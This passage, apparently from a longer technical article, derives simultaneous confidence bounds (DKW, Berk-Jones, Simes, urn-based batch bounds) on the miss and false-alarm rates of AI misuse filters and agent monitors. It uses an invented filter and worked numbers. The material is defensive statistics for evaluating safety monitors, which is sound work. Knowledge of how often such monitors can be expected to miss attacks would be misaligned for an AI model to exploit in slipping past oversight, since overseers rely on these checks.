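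4. Inspect the whole list along with any other data, and choose a level.

By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true miss rate is at most α at the listed threshold for every α simultaneously. With 1,000 examples, a 5% level gives k = 12, so the filter may miss 11 of them. An operator who had committed to 5% in advance could have used k = 39 and accepted 38 misses.

Sarkar and Kuchibhotla's margin uses ln(2/δ) instead of the ln(1/δ) above. The 2 comes from the two-sided DKW inequality, which bounds the true curve from above and below. For 1,000 examples, it raises the margin from 3.9 to 4.3 points and lowers the number of misses allowed at a 5% level from 11 to 7. A safety limit doesn't need the lower bound, because a filter that misses less than expected is not a safety problem. The lower bound is useful for ruling a filter out, though. At a threshold of 0.8, the invented filter's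 two-sided band runs from 8.9% to 21.1%, which is good evidence that it misses more than 5% there.

The authors tested their method in 100 simulations and on two public data sets, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and a set of airfoil noise measurements. Neither data set resembles traffic from people trying to get past a filter, so these experiments are weak evidence about how the bound would perform in that setting.

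If the scores are i.i.d. and have no ties, the chance that the bound fails somewhere on the curve is the same for every filter, so it can be calculated without experiments. By a standard approximation, it is 4.7% with 200 examples and 4.9% with 1,000. The DKW margin is therefore almost as small as a constant margin can be if the bound has to hold over the whole curve.

### Moving from 1% to 3% after seeing the false alarms

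Suppose an operator scores 1,000 harmful examples and picks the threshold at which the filter misses 10 of them. The observed miss rate is 1% and the bound is 4.9%. The benign test data then show that this threshold would flag 4% of ordinary requests. The operator raises the threshold until the filter misses 30 harmful examples. The false-alarm rate drops to 0.8%, the observed miss rate is 3%, and the bound is 6.9%.

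The operator can quote a miss-rate bound of 6.9% with 95% confidence, even though the harmful examples influenced the choice of threshold. Even an operator who deliberately searched for a threshold where the bound is false would have at most a 5% chance of finding one. If users complain after launch, the operator can change the threshold again without a new evaluation, as long as the filter and the distribution of harmful traffic stay the same.

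If the operator had committed in advance to a threshold that missed 30 examples, the exact binomial bound would have been 4.0%. The bound that holds at every threshold is almost three percentage points higher, but it lets the operator choose the threshold after the evaluation. Whether that flexibility justifies the looser bound depends on how likely the operator is to change plans. An operator with a firm 5% limit gains little from it, because the bound that holds at every threshold rules out the move to 3%.

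The operator must still fix the confidence level and the number of examples in advance. At 80% confidence the margin is 2.8 points, and the bound at the second threshold would be 5.8%. An operator who switches to 80% because 6.9% looks bad is again making a choice after seeing the results, this time about δ. Someone who keeps adding harmful examples until the bound looks good has, in effect, run many evaluations and reported only the last.

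The same inequality, applied to benign scores, bounds the false-alarm rate. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses it to set a threshold for a detector of unsafe inputs to language models. With m safe examples, the detector's false-alarm rate exceeds its target by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)). The paper presents this as a possible step for deployment and does not use it in its experiments.

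The operator can bound both error rates by dividing the failure probability between them. If each gets 2.5%, the margin is 6.1 percentage points for the invented filter's 500 harmful examples and 1.4 points for its 10,000 benign examples. At a threshold of 0.5, the operator could then state with 95% confidence that the filter both misses at most 10.1% of harmful inputs and flags at most 2.9% of benign ones.

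### Where the margin is too wide

Like the simple formula, the DKW margin is wide enough to cover the variation in a miss rate near 50%, but operators want thresholds with much lower miss rates. With 1,000 examples, the bound cannot fail at a threshold whose true miss rate is 3%, because the margin alone is larger than that. At a true miss rate of 10%, it fails in fewer than one evaluation in 100,000. Nearly all of the 5% failure probability comes from thresholds that would let a large share of attacks through.

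The obvious alternative is to compute a separate bound at each threshold, strict enough that all of the bounds probably hold. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), which studies when to trust a language model's verdicts on the quality of answers, describes this approach. Its method has two thresholds, so N calibration examples give up to N² candidate pairs, and each pair's bound is allowed a failure probability of only δ/N². The paper calls this correction "very loose" because neighbouring thresholds select almost the same examples. Its main experiments use thresholds chosen on the calibration data without the correction, so they lack the full guarantee.

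For a filter with a single threshold, 1,000 examples give 1,000 candidate values for that threshold. Applying the simple formula to each candidate with a failure probability of 0.005% gives a margin of 7.0 percentage points, compared with 3.9 from the DKW inequality. The DKW margin is smaller because the inequality accounts for neighbouring thresholds sharing most of their misses.

Using an exact binomial bound at each threshold changes the comparison. For 30 misses in 1,000, an exact bound with a failure probability of 0.005% is 5.7%, compared with 6.9% from DKW. The binomial calculation allows for much less variation when misses are rare, which more than offsets the crude correction for multiple thresholds. The DKW bound is easy to compute and explain, but an operator who wants a low miss rate should use a band that is narrower where misses are rare.

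### Choosing among several filters

The bound holds for every threshold on a single score, but it does not cover choosing between scores. Liang, Zhu and Barber note in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (2024) that calibrating the chosen model on separate data avoids the selection bias, but the extra data this requires is a problem when data are scarce.

An alternative is to use the same data for both steps and make the band for each filter strict enough that all the bands probably hold together. For K filters, each band gets a failure probability of δ/K, and the margin becomes

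√(ln(K/δ) / (2n)).

With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence overall, choosing among 20 filters instead of testing just one widens the margin from 3.9 to 5.5 points. Halving the data for a single filter to 500 examples would widen it by exactly the same amount. Each additional filter widens the margin by less, and with 1,000 filters it is 7.0 points.

Yang and Kuchibhotla (2021) prove a result of this kind in *Finite-sample Efficient Conformal Prediction*, for an analyst who calibrates K prediction methods on the same data and keeps the one with the narrowest prediction sets. Their margin contains ln(2K/δ), again because they use the two-sided inequality. For 20 filters and 1,000 examples, the margin is 5.8 percentage points.

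They also bound how far the average miss rate can exceed its target. With two methods and 1,000 examples, the bound is 3.7 points. For the earlier pair of equally good filters, the average rose by only about 0.4 points. The bound can be far larger than the harm in a particular case because it covers every possible pair of filters and every rule for choosing between them.

K must count every filter the operator could have chosen, including those discarded at once. An operator who mixes two classifiers and tries weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 has 21 filters. In a two-stage cascade, each setting of the first threshold also defines a different filter. Searching over all possible weights would make K infinite and this formula useless, although Yang and Kuchibhotla note that other results can still give a bound when the family of methods is simple enough.

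The list also has to exist before anyone sees the evaluation results. If a 21st filter is designed to catch the misses of the first 20, setting K to 21 does not make the bound cover it. Like any retrained filter, it has to be evaluated on fresh examples.

A similar correction applies to bounds for separate kinds of harm. Gao warns that a bound on an agent monitor's overall false-alarm rate is not a simultaneous guarantee for each group of tasks, or for a series of redeployments. The same is true of a bound on the overall miss rate, even one that holds at every threshold. A filter that misses 3% of all attacks might miss 1% of cyberattack requests and 11% of a smaller chemical category. Suppose the 1,000 examples fall into five equal categories and the operator wants 95% confidence in all five curves together. Each category then has 200 examples, and its bound is allowed a 1% chance of failure,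 which gives a margin of 10.7 percentage points.

The chance of error also accumulates over repeated evaluations. Suppose an operator tests a new version of the filter every month on fresh examples and publishes a 95% bound each time. If the evaluations are independent, the chance of publishing at least one false bound in a year could be up to 46%. With 1,000 examples a month, 95% confidence that all twelve bounds hold requires increasing the margin from 3.9 to 5.2 percentage points.

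### Tied and rounded scores

The bound still holds when scores tie, although the proof above assumed they never do. Suppose a filter returns only multiples of 0.1. Adding a random number between 0 and 0.01 to each score would break all the ties without moving any score past the next multiple of 0.1. The DKW inequality holds at every threshold on the new scale, including the multiples of 0.1, where the filter misses the same examples as before. Because the original scale has fewer thresholds at which the bound could fail, the chance that it fails at any of them is no higher than on the new scale.

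The evaluation has to treat scores equal to the threshold the same way the deployed filter does. In the earlier example, 3% of harmful examples scored 0 and another 9% scored 0.1. If the filter flags scores of 0.1 or more, it misses 3%, and with 1,000 examples the bound is 6.9%. If it flags only scores above 0.1, it misses 12%, and the bound is 15.9%. If the evaluation script used the first rule and the deployed filter used the second, the reported bound would be less than half the correct one.

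Gao ran into this problem when setting thresholds to limit false alarms. The bound required an alarm only for scores strictly above the threshold, but the records for one benchmark also allowed an alarm for scores equal to it. Gao corrected the comparison after the test. No test score equaled a threshold, so none of the monitor's decisions changed.

Rounding can cause a similar mismatch. If the evaluation log keeps two decimal places and the live system keeps more, a harmful input that scores 0.496 is logged as 0.50, so it counts as caught at a threshold of 0.50 in the evaluation but gets through in deployment.

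An operator who knows in advance that a filter has only a few possible scores can get a tighter bound than DKW gives. A filter with eleven possible scores can miss something at only ten thresholds, because the lowest one flags everything. The operator can compute an exact binomial bound at each of the ten, with a failure probability of 0.5% each. For 30 misses in 1,000, the bound is 4.7%, compared with 6.9% from DKW, and the operator can still choose any threshold after the evaluation.

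## Sharper bounds for small miss rates and the data they need

To certify a miss rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, the DKW bound needs 14,979 harmful examples, even if the filter misses none of them. An operator who commits in advance to using the lowest score among the harmful examples as the threshold needs 299. Most of this difference comes from the DKW bound adding the same margin everywhere on the curve, and only a small part comes from the freedom to choose the threshold after the evaluation.

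That margin has to be wide enough for miss rates near 50%, where the observed rate varies most. With 1,000 examples, the standard deviation of the observed rate is 1.6 percentage points if the true rate is 50%, but only 0.3 points if it is 1%.

### An equal chance of failure at every rank

The Berk-Jones band spreads the failure probability evenly over the ranks. Berk and Jones proposed the underlying statistic in 1979, along with an approximation that was easier to compute at the time, and the approximation became better known. Moscovich, Nadler and Spiegelman (2013), in *On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation*, argue that modern computers make the approximation unnecessary. For a misuse filter, the exact version works as follows:

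1. The true miss rate at the k-th lowest harmful score follows the Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. For each k, take the value that this distribution exceeds with a small probability c, and use it as the bound for that rank.
2. Choose c so that the chance of at least one false bound, over all n ranks, equals δ.

A computer can find c by simulation. It draws n uniform random numbers, sorts them, and calculates for each rank the probability of a value at least that high. It records the smallest of these n probabilities and repeats the procedure many times. For δ = 5%, c is the value that 5% of the recorded probabilities fall below. Moscovich and colleagues also give an exact algorithm whose running time grows with n².

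With two harmful examples, c is 2.7%. The bounds are 83.5% at the lower score and 98.6% at the higher one, and the chance that at least one is false is exactly 5%. The DKW bounds were 86.5% and 100%, with a 1.8% chance that at least one was false.

For 1,000 examples and δ = 5%, c is about 0.1%, from the corrected formula for Q–Q plots. That formula splits each rank's 0.1% chance of error between two directions. An operator who only wants an upper bound can use all of it for one direction, because the overall 5% no longer has to cover both. The resulting bound on the miss rate is about 0.7% with no misses and about 5.1% with 30, compared with DKW bounds of 3.9% and 6.9%.

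The operator would get the same 0.1% failure probability per rank by dividing 5% equally among 50 ranks. Covering all 1,000 ranks therefore requires a per-rank failure probability no lower than covering 50 separate ones would, because neighbouring ranks tend to fail together. Moscovich and colleagues prove that the equivalent number of ranks approaches 2 log n · log log n for very large n. The formula is still well off at 1,000 examples, where it gives 27 instead of 50, but it shows how slowly the number grows, reaching 73 for a million examples.

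### Measuring the gap with Kullback–Leibler divergence

The approximate version, which Owen turned into a confidence band in 1995, replaces the Beta probabilities with a formula. It compares an observed miss rate s with a possible true rate u by their *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

K(s, u) = s log(s/u) + (1 − s) log((1 − s)/(1 − u)).

The divergence K(s, u) is zero when s and u are equal and grows as u moves away from s. If the true miss rate is u and s is less than u, the chance of observing a miss rate of s or lower in n independent examples is at most exp(−nK(s, u)). When s is zero, this bound equals (1 − u)ⁿ, the exact chance of observing no misses.

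The same gap in percentage points gives a larger divergence K near zero than near 50%. K is 0.0002 for an observed rate of 49% and a true rate of 50%, and 0.0011 for 4% and 5%. A band that allows the same divergence everywhere is therefore narrower near 0% and 100%.

The computer again draws n uniform random numbers. For every u between 0 and 1, it computes nK(s, u), where s is the share of numbers below u, and it records the largest value. The critical value is the 95th percentile of these largest values over many repetitions. The bound for an observed miss rate s is the largest u for which nK(s, u) does not exceed the critical value. These steps don't use the harmful examples, so an operator can compute the whole list of bounds before the evaluation. The bounds remain valid when scores are tied, because Sarkar and Kuchibhotla prove that ties can only make the critical value more conservative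 than necessary.

*Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (Dümbgen and Wellner, 2014) gives 5.66 as the critical value of the two-sided 95% band for n = 500. If the filter misses none of the 500 misuse examples, the upper bound u on its miss rate solves −500 log(1 − u) = 5.66, so u is about 1.1%.

### The Dümbgen–Wellner correction

The Berk-Jones band is wider than the DKW band in the middle of the curve, where its width shrinks like √(log log n / n) as n grows, slightly more slowly than DKW's 1/√n. Near the ends, its width shrinks like log log n / n, which is much faster than 1/√n.

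Dümbgen and Wellner wanted a band that was good in both places. They allow a larger divergence near the ends than in the middle, by adding a correction to the critical value:

C(t) + νD(t), where C(t) = log log(e / (4t(1 − t))) and D(t) = log(1 + C(t)²).

Here t is roughly the observed miss rate and ν is a constant, set to 1.1 in the example. The correction is zero at a miss rate of 50%, 1.1 at 10% and 2.7 at 1%. Large divergences are more likely to occur by chance when the miss rate is near 0% or 100%. The correction accounts for most of this, so the critical value can be lower. For n = 500, the critical value is 4.25, based on 40,000 simulations. The total allowance is therefore 4.25 at a miss rate of 50% and about 6.9 at 1%, while the Berk-Jones band allows 5.66 at every miss rate.

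The table applies these critical values to the invented filter with 500 harmful examples. All three bands are two-sided. The last column uses Dümbgen and Wellner's simulated constant margin of 6.0 points. The one-sided DKW margin is 5.5 points.

| Misses out of 500 | Rank fixed in advance | Berk-Jones | Dümbgen–Wellner | Constant width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 3.3% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
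| 20 | 5.8% | 7.7% | 8.1% | 10.0% |
| 75 | 17.9% | 20.9% | 20.7% | 21.0% |

At a threshold of 0.5, where the filter has 20 misses, Berk-Jones lets the operator quote a bound of 7.7% instead of the 9.5% from DKW, and the operator can still choose the threshold after the evaluation. At 0.8, with 75 misses, switching bands barely lowers the bound. With 250 misses, DKW's constant-width band gives the tightest bound of the three, at 56.0% compared with 56.6% for Dümbgen–Wellner and 57.5% for Berk-Jones.

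The correction makes the band tighter in the middle but looser at the ends, which suits a misuse filter poorly. In this example, the plain Berk-Jones band is tighter for observed miss rates up to about 10%. In theory, the two bands become equally good near zero as n grows, but Dümbgen and Wellner acknowledge that this takes huge samples. For the lowest ranks, their margin was 1.5 to 2 times the Berk-Jones margin with up to 10,000 examples.

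Sarkar and Kuchibhotla nevertheless recommend a later version of the Dümbgen–Wellner band for choosing a conformal level after seeing the data. In their experiments, they compared it with DKW but did not test the Berk-Jones band. On the airfoil measurements, with 300 calibration examples, the Dümbgen–Wellner band gave narrower prediction intervals than DKW for levels up to about 25%, and DKW gave narrower ones above that. For a filter that is allowed to miss a few per cent of attacks, both bands in the Berk-Jones family are clearly better than DKW, and the plain Berk-Jones band is usually the better of the two.

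No band can do much better than these at the lowest thresholds. Suppose a share r/n of harmful traffic consists of an attack that scores below everything else. An evaluation set of n examples contains no such attack with probability (1 − r/n)ⁿ, or about e⁻ʳ, and then looks exactly like a set from traffic without the attack. A band whose lowest bound was often below r/n would therefore often be false for traffic that includes the attack. Dümbgen and Wellner use this argument to derive a limit for every valid band. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the lowest bound can be under 0.1% in at most 14% of evaluations.

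### The Simes band

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, built a band specifically for small error rates. They wanted to detect outliers while limiting false alarms, and to let the user pick the detection threshold after seeing the error curve. Their band comes from a generalisation of Simes's inequality, a result about testing many hypotheses at once. It has an explicit formula, so it needs no simulation. For the j-th lowest score, the bound is

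1 − [δ × (n + 1 − j)(n − j)…(n + 2 − j − k) / (n(n − 1)…(n + 1 − k))]^(1/k),

with k factors in both products. Bates and colleagues set k to n/2, which makes the bounds small at low ranks and leaves them useless at high ones. At the lowest score, where the filter misses nothing, the two products cancel and the bound is 1 − δ^(2/n). For n = 1,000 and δ = 5%, that is 0.60%.

The Simes band is tighter than the traditional ones at the small miss rates where misuse filters operate. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla describe it as much wider, which is true over most of the curve. With 30 misses in 1,000, the Simes bound is 4.7%, tighter than Berk-Jones (5.1%) and DKW (6.9%). With 100 misses, it is 14.4%, wider than both Berk-Jones (13.3%) and DKW (13.9%).

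A more serious weakness is that the Simes margin does not shrink to zero as the evaluation set grows. If the filter misses 3% of harmful examples, the bound is still 4.2% even with unlimited data. Bates and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid for larger sets. At each rank, it takes the lower of the Simes bound and a second curve that tightens with more data. A simulation adjusts the second curve until the combination has the required confidence, which takes a few seconds for 10,000 examples. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) uses simulation in a similar way for finite batches of test cases, with an adjustable shape that can favour the thresholds of most interest.

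### Naming the candidates in advance

An operator rarely needs a bound at every possible threshold. Thresholds that miss half of all attacks are unusable, and most operators could list a few candidates before the evaluation. With fewer candidates, each bound can have a larger share of the failure probability.

Suppose the operator of the invented filter had named 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 as the only candidate thresholds before the evaluation. Each exact binomial bound then gets a failure probability of 1.67%. With 20 misses in 500 at a threshold of 0.5, the bound is 6.3%, half a percentage point above the 5.8% for a single threshold fixed in advance and over three points below the DKW bound. The 6.3% bound would be valid even though the operator, who had planned on 5%, settled for 0.5 after looking at the curve.

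The list can also consist of ranks. With 1,000 examples and 20 ranks, each rank gets a failure probability of 0.25%. At the lowest score, with no misses, the bound is

1 − 0.0025^(1/1000) = 0.60%.

A rank fixed in advance gives a bound of 0.30%, and DKW gives 3.9%. The 20-rank bound equals the Simes bound here because 5% squared happens to equal 5% divided by 20. With 30 misses, the 20-rank bound is 4.8% if the corresponding rank is one of the 20.

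Twenty well-spaced ranks are enough to cover every threshold in a range. For example, an operator could list the ranks with 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 95 misses. If the final threshold misses seven examples, the bound for ten misses still applies, because a lower threshold cannot have a higher true miss rate. That bound is 2.2%, compared with 1.8% if the operator had listed the rank with seven misses, and 4.6% for the DKW bound.

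Operators who think in terms of false alarms can list 20 false-alarm limits instead. They use a separate benign data set to convert each limit into a threshold, then compute a binomial bound for each threshold at 0.25%. The thresholds don't depend on the harmful scores, so the operator can use those scores to choose among the 20.

For a continuous range of thresholds, a more refined method restricts the Berk-Jones band to that range. In *Quantile Risk Control*, Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022) leave out the ranks beyond the declared range when they calculate c, so c can be larger for the ranks that remain. They tested this on an image-recognition task by bounding the size of a classifier's errors after excluding a given share of the worst images. For a single share chosen in advance, a bound from one rank guaranteed an error of at most 0.166, compared with 0.179 for the Berk-Jones band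 and 0.287 for a constant-width band. For an average over a range of shares, the bound was 0.189 with the full Berk-Jones band, 0.182 with the restricted one and 0.581 with the constant-width band.

In this test, changing from constant width to Berk-Jones helped far more than restricting the range did, and the same is likely for misuse filters. Restricting 1,000 ranks to the lowest 100 still keeps roughly a third of the well-separated ranks, which determine how much the bound must loosen to hold at every rank in the range. Even the restricted version can be too cautious. In tests with 200 calibration examples, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, found that restricted Berk-Jones bounds on averages of this kind held in all 1,000 repetitions.

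The operator has to base a declared range on something other than the evaluation scores, such as an earlier evaluation of a similar filter or the staff's capacity to review flags. If every threshold on the list causes too many false alarms, the operator has to fall back on a band that covers the whole curve. To allow for this while keeping 95% confidence overall, the operator could assign a failure probability of 4% to the list and 1% to the band.

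### How many examples a limit requires

The table shows how many harmful examples an operator needs to certify a limit on the miss rate with 95% confidence. For the 20-rank column, the operator names 20 ranks in advance, divides the failure probability equally among them, and uses one of them. The DKW column allows any threshold.

| Limit on miss rate | Observed misses | One rank, fixed in advance | 20 ranks | DKW, any threshold |
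|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 59 | 117 | 600 |
| 5% | 10 | 336 | 446 | 958 |
| 1% | 0 | 299 | 597 | 14,979 |
| 1% | 10 | 1,693 | 2,254 | 16,920 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 2,995 | 5,989 | about 1.5 million |
| 0.1% | 10 | 16,959 | 22,596 | about 1.5 million |

Lowering the limit by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many examples with one rank or 20 ranks, but up to a hundred times as many with DKW. A thousand examples are enough for DKW at a limit of 5%, but far too few at 0.1%. The Berk-Jones band also allows any threshold, and for a 1% limit with no misses it needs roughly 700 examples, compared with 14,979 for DKW.

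An operator can reach zero misses by setting the threshold at the lowest harmful score, but the filter then flags more benign traffic. With a larger evaluation set, the operator can allow some misses and run the filter closer to its limit. For a 1% limit with a single rank, the true miss rate averages 0.33% with 299 examples and no misses, and 0.65% with 1,693 examples and ten misses. With DKW, 14,979 examples and no misses, it averages 0.007%. The filter would then be about 150 times stricter than the limit requires, and ordinary users would face more false alarms.

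When there are no misses, simultaneity multiplies the number of examples by about

1 + log K / log(1/δ),

where K is the number of ranks on the list. At 95% confidence, three ranks cost 37% more data and 20 ranks cost twice as much. At 99% confidence, 20 ranks cost only 65% more, since the operator already needs a larger set for a single rank. The relative cost also falls as misses accumulate. With ten misses, 20 ranks need about a third more data than one.

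Certifying several ranks at once is hardest for an operator with barely enough harmful examples to certify one. Google DeepMind's test data, for instance, had 918 short attack prompts. With that many, an operator could certify a 1% limit at a single rank with up to four misses. To certify 20 ranks at once, the operator could allow only one miss, so they would have to set a lower threshold and accept more false alarms. DKW could not certify a limit below 4.0%, even with no misses.

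## Bounding the misses in a batch of future traffic

The miss rate M(t) describes all harmful traffic of a given kind. An operator may care more about one batch, such as the next 100 harmful requests. If the true miss rate is 3%, the filter misses three of the 100 on average, but it misses six or more in about 8% of such batches. A bound on M(t) does not account for this variation between batches.

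A bound for a batch is wider because it has to allow for chance in both the evaluation set and the batch, but it assumes only that the examples are exchangeable.

### Future ranks as draws from an urn

Suppose the evaluation set has two harmful examples with different scores. The scores divide the scale into three gaps: below both, between them, and above both. If all orderings of these two scores and the next harmful example's score are equally likely, the next score falls in each gap with probability 1/3. With the threshold at the lower score, the filter misses any harmful example that scores in the lowest gap.

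If the first future example falls in the gap below the threshold, its score splits that gap in two. Two of the four gaps are then below the threshold, so the filter misses the second future example with probability 2/4. If the first example falls elsewhere, that probability is 1/4.

A *Pólya urn* produces the same probabilities. It starts with one ball for each gap, each a different colour. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. In this example, the filter misses neither of the next two harmful examples with probability 1/2, one with probability 1/3, and both with probability 1/6. If the misses were independent, the probability of missing both would be 1/9. Misses cluster because both future examples face the same threshold. A first miss suggests that the threshold is high, which makes a second miss more likely even though the second attack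 is no stronger.

Gazin and colleagues prove that this works for any number of examples. With n evaluation scores, the urn starts with n + 1 colours, and the next m scores fall into the gaps like m successive draws. The scores must be exchangeable and have no ties, but their distribution doesn't matter, because the ranks depend only on the order of the n + m scores.

When the evaluation set is small, the miss rate in a batch of future traffic is uncertain even if the batch is large. For example, if the evaluation set has one example and the threshold equals its score, every number of misses from 0 to 100 is equally likely in the next 100 harmful requests.

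For a rank fixed in advance, two colours are enough, one for misses and one for catches, and Marques gives the exact distribution. With n = 1,000 and k = 50, the filter misses an average of 5.0 of the next 100 harmful requests, and at most 9 with probability 96.5%. The standard deviation is 2.3 misses. Most of this uncertainty comes from the small batch, since the standard deviation would still be 2.2 if the operator knew that the true miss rate was exactly 5%.

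### A margin for every threshold

Gazin's team also derived a version of the DKW inequality for batches. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the next m harmful examples that score below S₍ₖ₎ is at most

k/(n + 1) + λ

for every k. The margin λ depends on an *effective sample size*,

τ = nm/(n + m),

which is smaller than both n and m. The chance that the bound fails at any threshold is at most

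[1 + 2√(2π) λτ/√(n + m)] exp(−2τλ²).

The exponential is the DKW formula with τ in place of n. The factor in front comes from applying the DKW inequality twice, to the evaluation scores and to the batch, and combining the two errors.

To find λ, the operator starts with λ = 1 and repeatedly replaces it with

√([ln(1/δ) + ln(1 + 2√(2π) τλ/√(n + m))] / (2τ)).

For n = 1,000, m = 100 and δ = 5%, τ is 90.9. The first three steps give margins of 17.7, 15.2 and 15.1 percentage points, and the margin settles at 15.0. Every step gives a valid margin, so the operator can stop at any point. *Adaptive Uncertainty Quantification on Simplicial Complexes with Conformalized Simplicial Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same procedure and notes that the margin is valid at every step.

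| Harmful requests in the batch | Margin with 1,000 evaluation examples, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 42.0 points |
| 100 | 15.0 points |
| 1,000 | 6.8 points |
| 10,000 | 4.8 points |
| No limit | 3.9 points |

The margin for an unlimited batch equals the DKW margin for the population. For a batch of 100, the margin is at least 12.2 percentage points, even with unlimited evaluation data.

This margin, like the original DKW margin, is too wide where misses are rare. An operator who chooses 20 ranks in advance can apply the exact urn distribution to each rank with a failure probability of 0.25% per rank. The table compares the resulting limits for the next 100 harmful requests.

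| Misses in 1,000 evaluation examples | Average misses in next 100 | Limit, one rank fixed in advance | Limit, 20 ranks | Limit, DKW-type, any threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| 30 | 3.1 | 6 | 9 | 18 |

The Simes inequality also gives a limit at every threshold. At 95% confidence, the share missed is less than 20 times its average. If the evaluation had no misses, the Simes limit is one miss in the next 100, compared with 15 from the DKW-type bound. If the evaluation had 30 misses, the Simes limit is 61 and the DKW-type limit is 18.

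### Simulating the ranks

Because the distribution of the ranks is known exactly, a computer can simulate it. Song and colleagues build their bounds this way:

1. Draw n + m uniform random numbers and treat the first n as evaluation scores and the rest as the batch.
2. For each expected share u, calculate how far the batch's actual share exceeds it, divided by a chosen function of u. Record the largest result.
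3. Repeat B times, and use a high percentile of the recorded values to set the margin at every u.

Dividing by a constant gives a margin of constant width. For n = 1,000 and m = 100, simulation would reduce this margin from 15.0 points to between 12 and 13. Dividing by √(u(1 − u)) makes the margin narrow where misses are rare, because the standard deviation of the share missed is nearly proportional to it.

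The number of simulations can be small because the real batch is exchangeable with the simulated ones. With 99 simulations and δ = 5%, the operator can use the 95th smallest recorded value, and the bound will hold with probability between 95% and 96%, taking into account the randomness of the simulations. Running more simulations makes the margin less dependent on chance.

Song's team compared several shapes with n = m = 100 and 90% confidence. The Berk-Jones shape was too conservative over most of the curve and competitive only at expected shares below 10%. A misuse filter's miss rate is normally below 10%, so the conservatism over the rest of the curve matters less here than in their applications.

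### What exchangeability is enough for

Sarkar and Kuchibhotla proved their bound for i.i.d. examples and left open whether it extends to exchangeable ones. For a finite batch, the urn result gives the same kind of bound and requires only exchangeability. For example, an operator might pick 1,000 of 1,100 harmful transcripts at random for evaluation and treat the other 100 as the batch. The batch bound holds here because the scores are exchangeable, even though they are not independent.

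The 95% means different things for i.i.d. and exchangeable examples. If the examples are i.i.d., each threshold has a fixed true miss rate, and the bounds hold at every threshold for 95% of evaluation sets. Given the evaluation set and the chosen threshold, future examples are missed independently, each with probability equal to the true miss rate. If the examples are only exchangeable, the 95% is a probability over the draw of the evaluation set and the batch together, and it may be lower for a particular evaluation set.

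In the earlier example of ten shuffled transcripts, the claim "no misses in a batch of one" is valid at 90% confidence, even though the first nine transcripts already determine whether it is true.

In an infinite exchangeable stream, the share of misuse examples that the filter misses converges to a long-run rate, and the DKW margin of 3.9 points applies to that rate. Bounding the miss rate of one fixed population still requires i.i.d. examples or another assumption that ties the evaluation set to that population.

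Exchangeability also allows scores that adapt to live traffic. Gazin's team let the scoring method learn from the pooled evaluation and batch inputs, provided that it ignores their order. The resulting scores depend on each other but remain exchangeable. In three public data sets, including one of credit card fraud, the team detected more outliers with these scores than with a fixed score at the same error target.

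### When nobody knows how many attacks are coming

The margin depends on m, the number of harmful requests in the batch. An operator doesn't know m in advance and may not know it afterwards, because a missed attack looks like ordinary traffic.

One solution is to assume a maximum number of harmful requests. If the filter missed 30 of 1,000 evaluation examples and the operator expects at most 1,000 harmful requests next month, the DKW-type limit is 98 misses. The limit also holds if fewer harmful requests arrive, since a smaller batch cannot contain more misses. But if only 50 arrive, a limit of 98 is useless because there cannot be more than 50 misses.

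The number of flagged requests also limits how many harmful ones the filter can have missed. Gazin's team estimate the unknown number of normal cases in a mixed batch, and the same calculation works for harmful requests. Suppose the filter flags 60 live requests at the threshold that missed 30 evaluation examples. It cannot have caught more than 60 harmful ones. If the batch had contained 76 or more, then under the bound the filter would have caught more than 60 of them. The operator can therefore state with 95% confidence that the batch contained at most 75 harmful requests and that the filter missed at most 15. Both limits follow from the same bound, so the operator does not need to divide the failure probability between them.

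False alarms weaken this method because the calculation treats every flagged request as possibly harmful. With 10,000 flags, nearly all of them false, the limits would rise to about 10,800 harmful requests and 850 misses.

### The share of flagged users who are benign

When a flag can lead to a ban, an operator also wants to know what share of flagged users are innocent. Statisticians call this share the *false discovery proportion*. It differs from the false-alarm rate, which is the share of benign users whom the filter flags. Song's team give a bound on the false discovery proportion that holds at every threshold at once.

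Here, the n evaluation examples are benign users and the m future examples are all the users in a live batch. The operator bounds the number of benign users above the threshold, then divides that bound by the known number of flags to bound the share of flagged users who are benign. The number of benign users in the batch is unknown, so the basic method replaces each harmful user's score with a hypothetical benign one, which can only increase the count of benign users above the threshold.

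Suppose the invented filter's 10,000 benign examples came from different users. At a threshold of 0.8, it flagged 10 of them. If the operator had named three thresholds in advance, the exact urn calculation would give an upper bound of 23 benign users flagged at 0.8 among the next 10,000 users, with 95% confidence across all three thresholds. If the filter flags 60 of those 10,000 users, the bound means that at most 23 of the 60, or about 38%, are benign.

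If only one user in 10,000 is harmful, the filter would flag about 11 people, so a limit of 23 benign flags would be uninformative because it exceeds the total number flagged. Better statistical methods would not help much, because about ten of the 11 would be benign. The bound is most useful where harmful users are common, for example among users whom an earlier check has flagged.

Song's team tighten the basic bound by estimating an upper limit on the number of benign cases, much as in the calculation for harmful requests. They also use the fact that each new flag adds at most one false flag. For example, if at most 23 of 60 flags are false and a lower threshold adds five flags, then at most 28 of the 65 are false.

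Two experiments tested the bounds at a target of 90% confidence. The first used artificial data with 1,000 evaluation cases and 1,000 test cases, 90% of which were normal, and the bound held at every threshold in 96 of 100 runs. The second used a public set of 30,060 pairs of drugs and disease targets, and the bound held in 92 of 100 runs. A method with exactly 90% confidence would usually hold in 87 to 93 runs, so the drug result is consistent with the target and the artificial result suggests that the bound is somewhat conservative. Both experiments drew the evaluation and test cases from the same source, so they check the mathematics but not the assumptions behind it.

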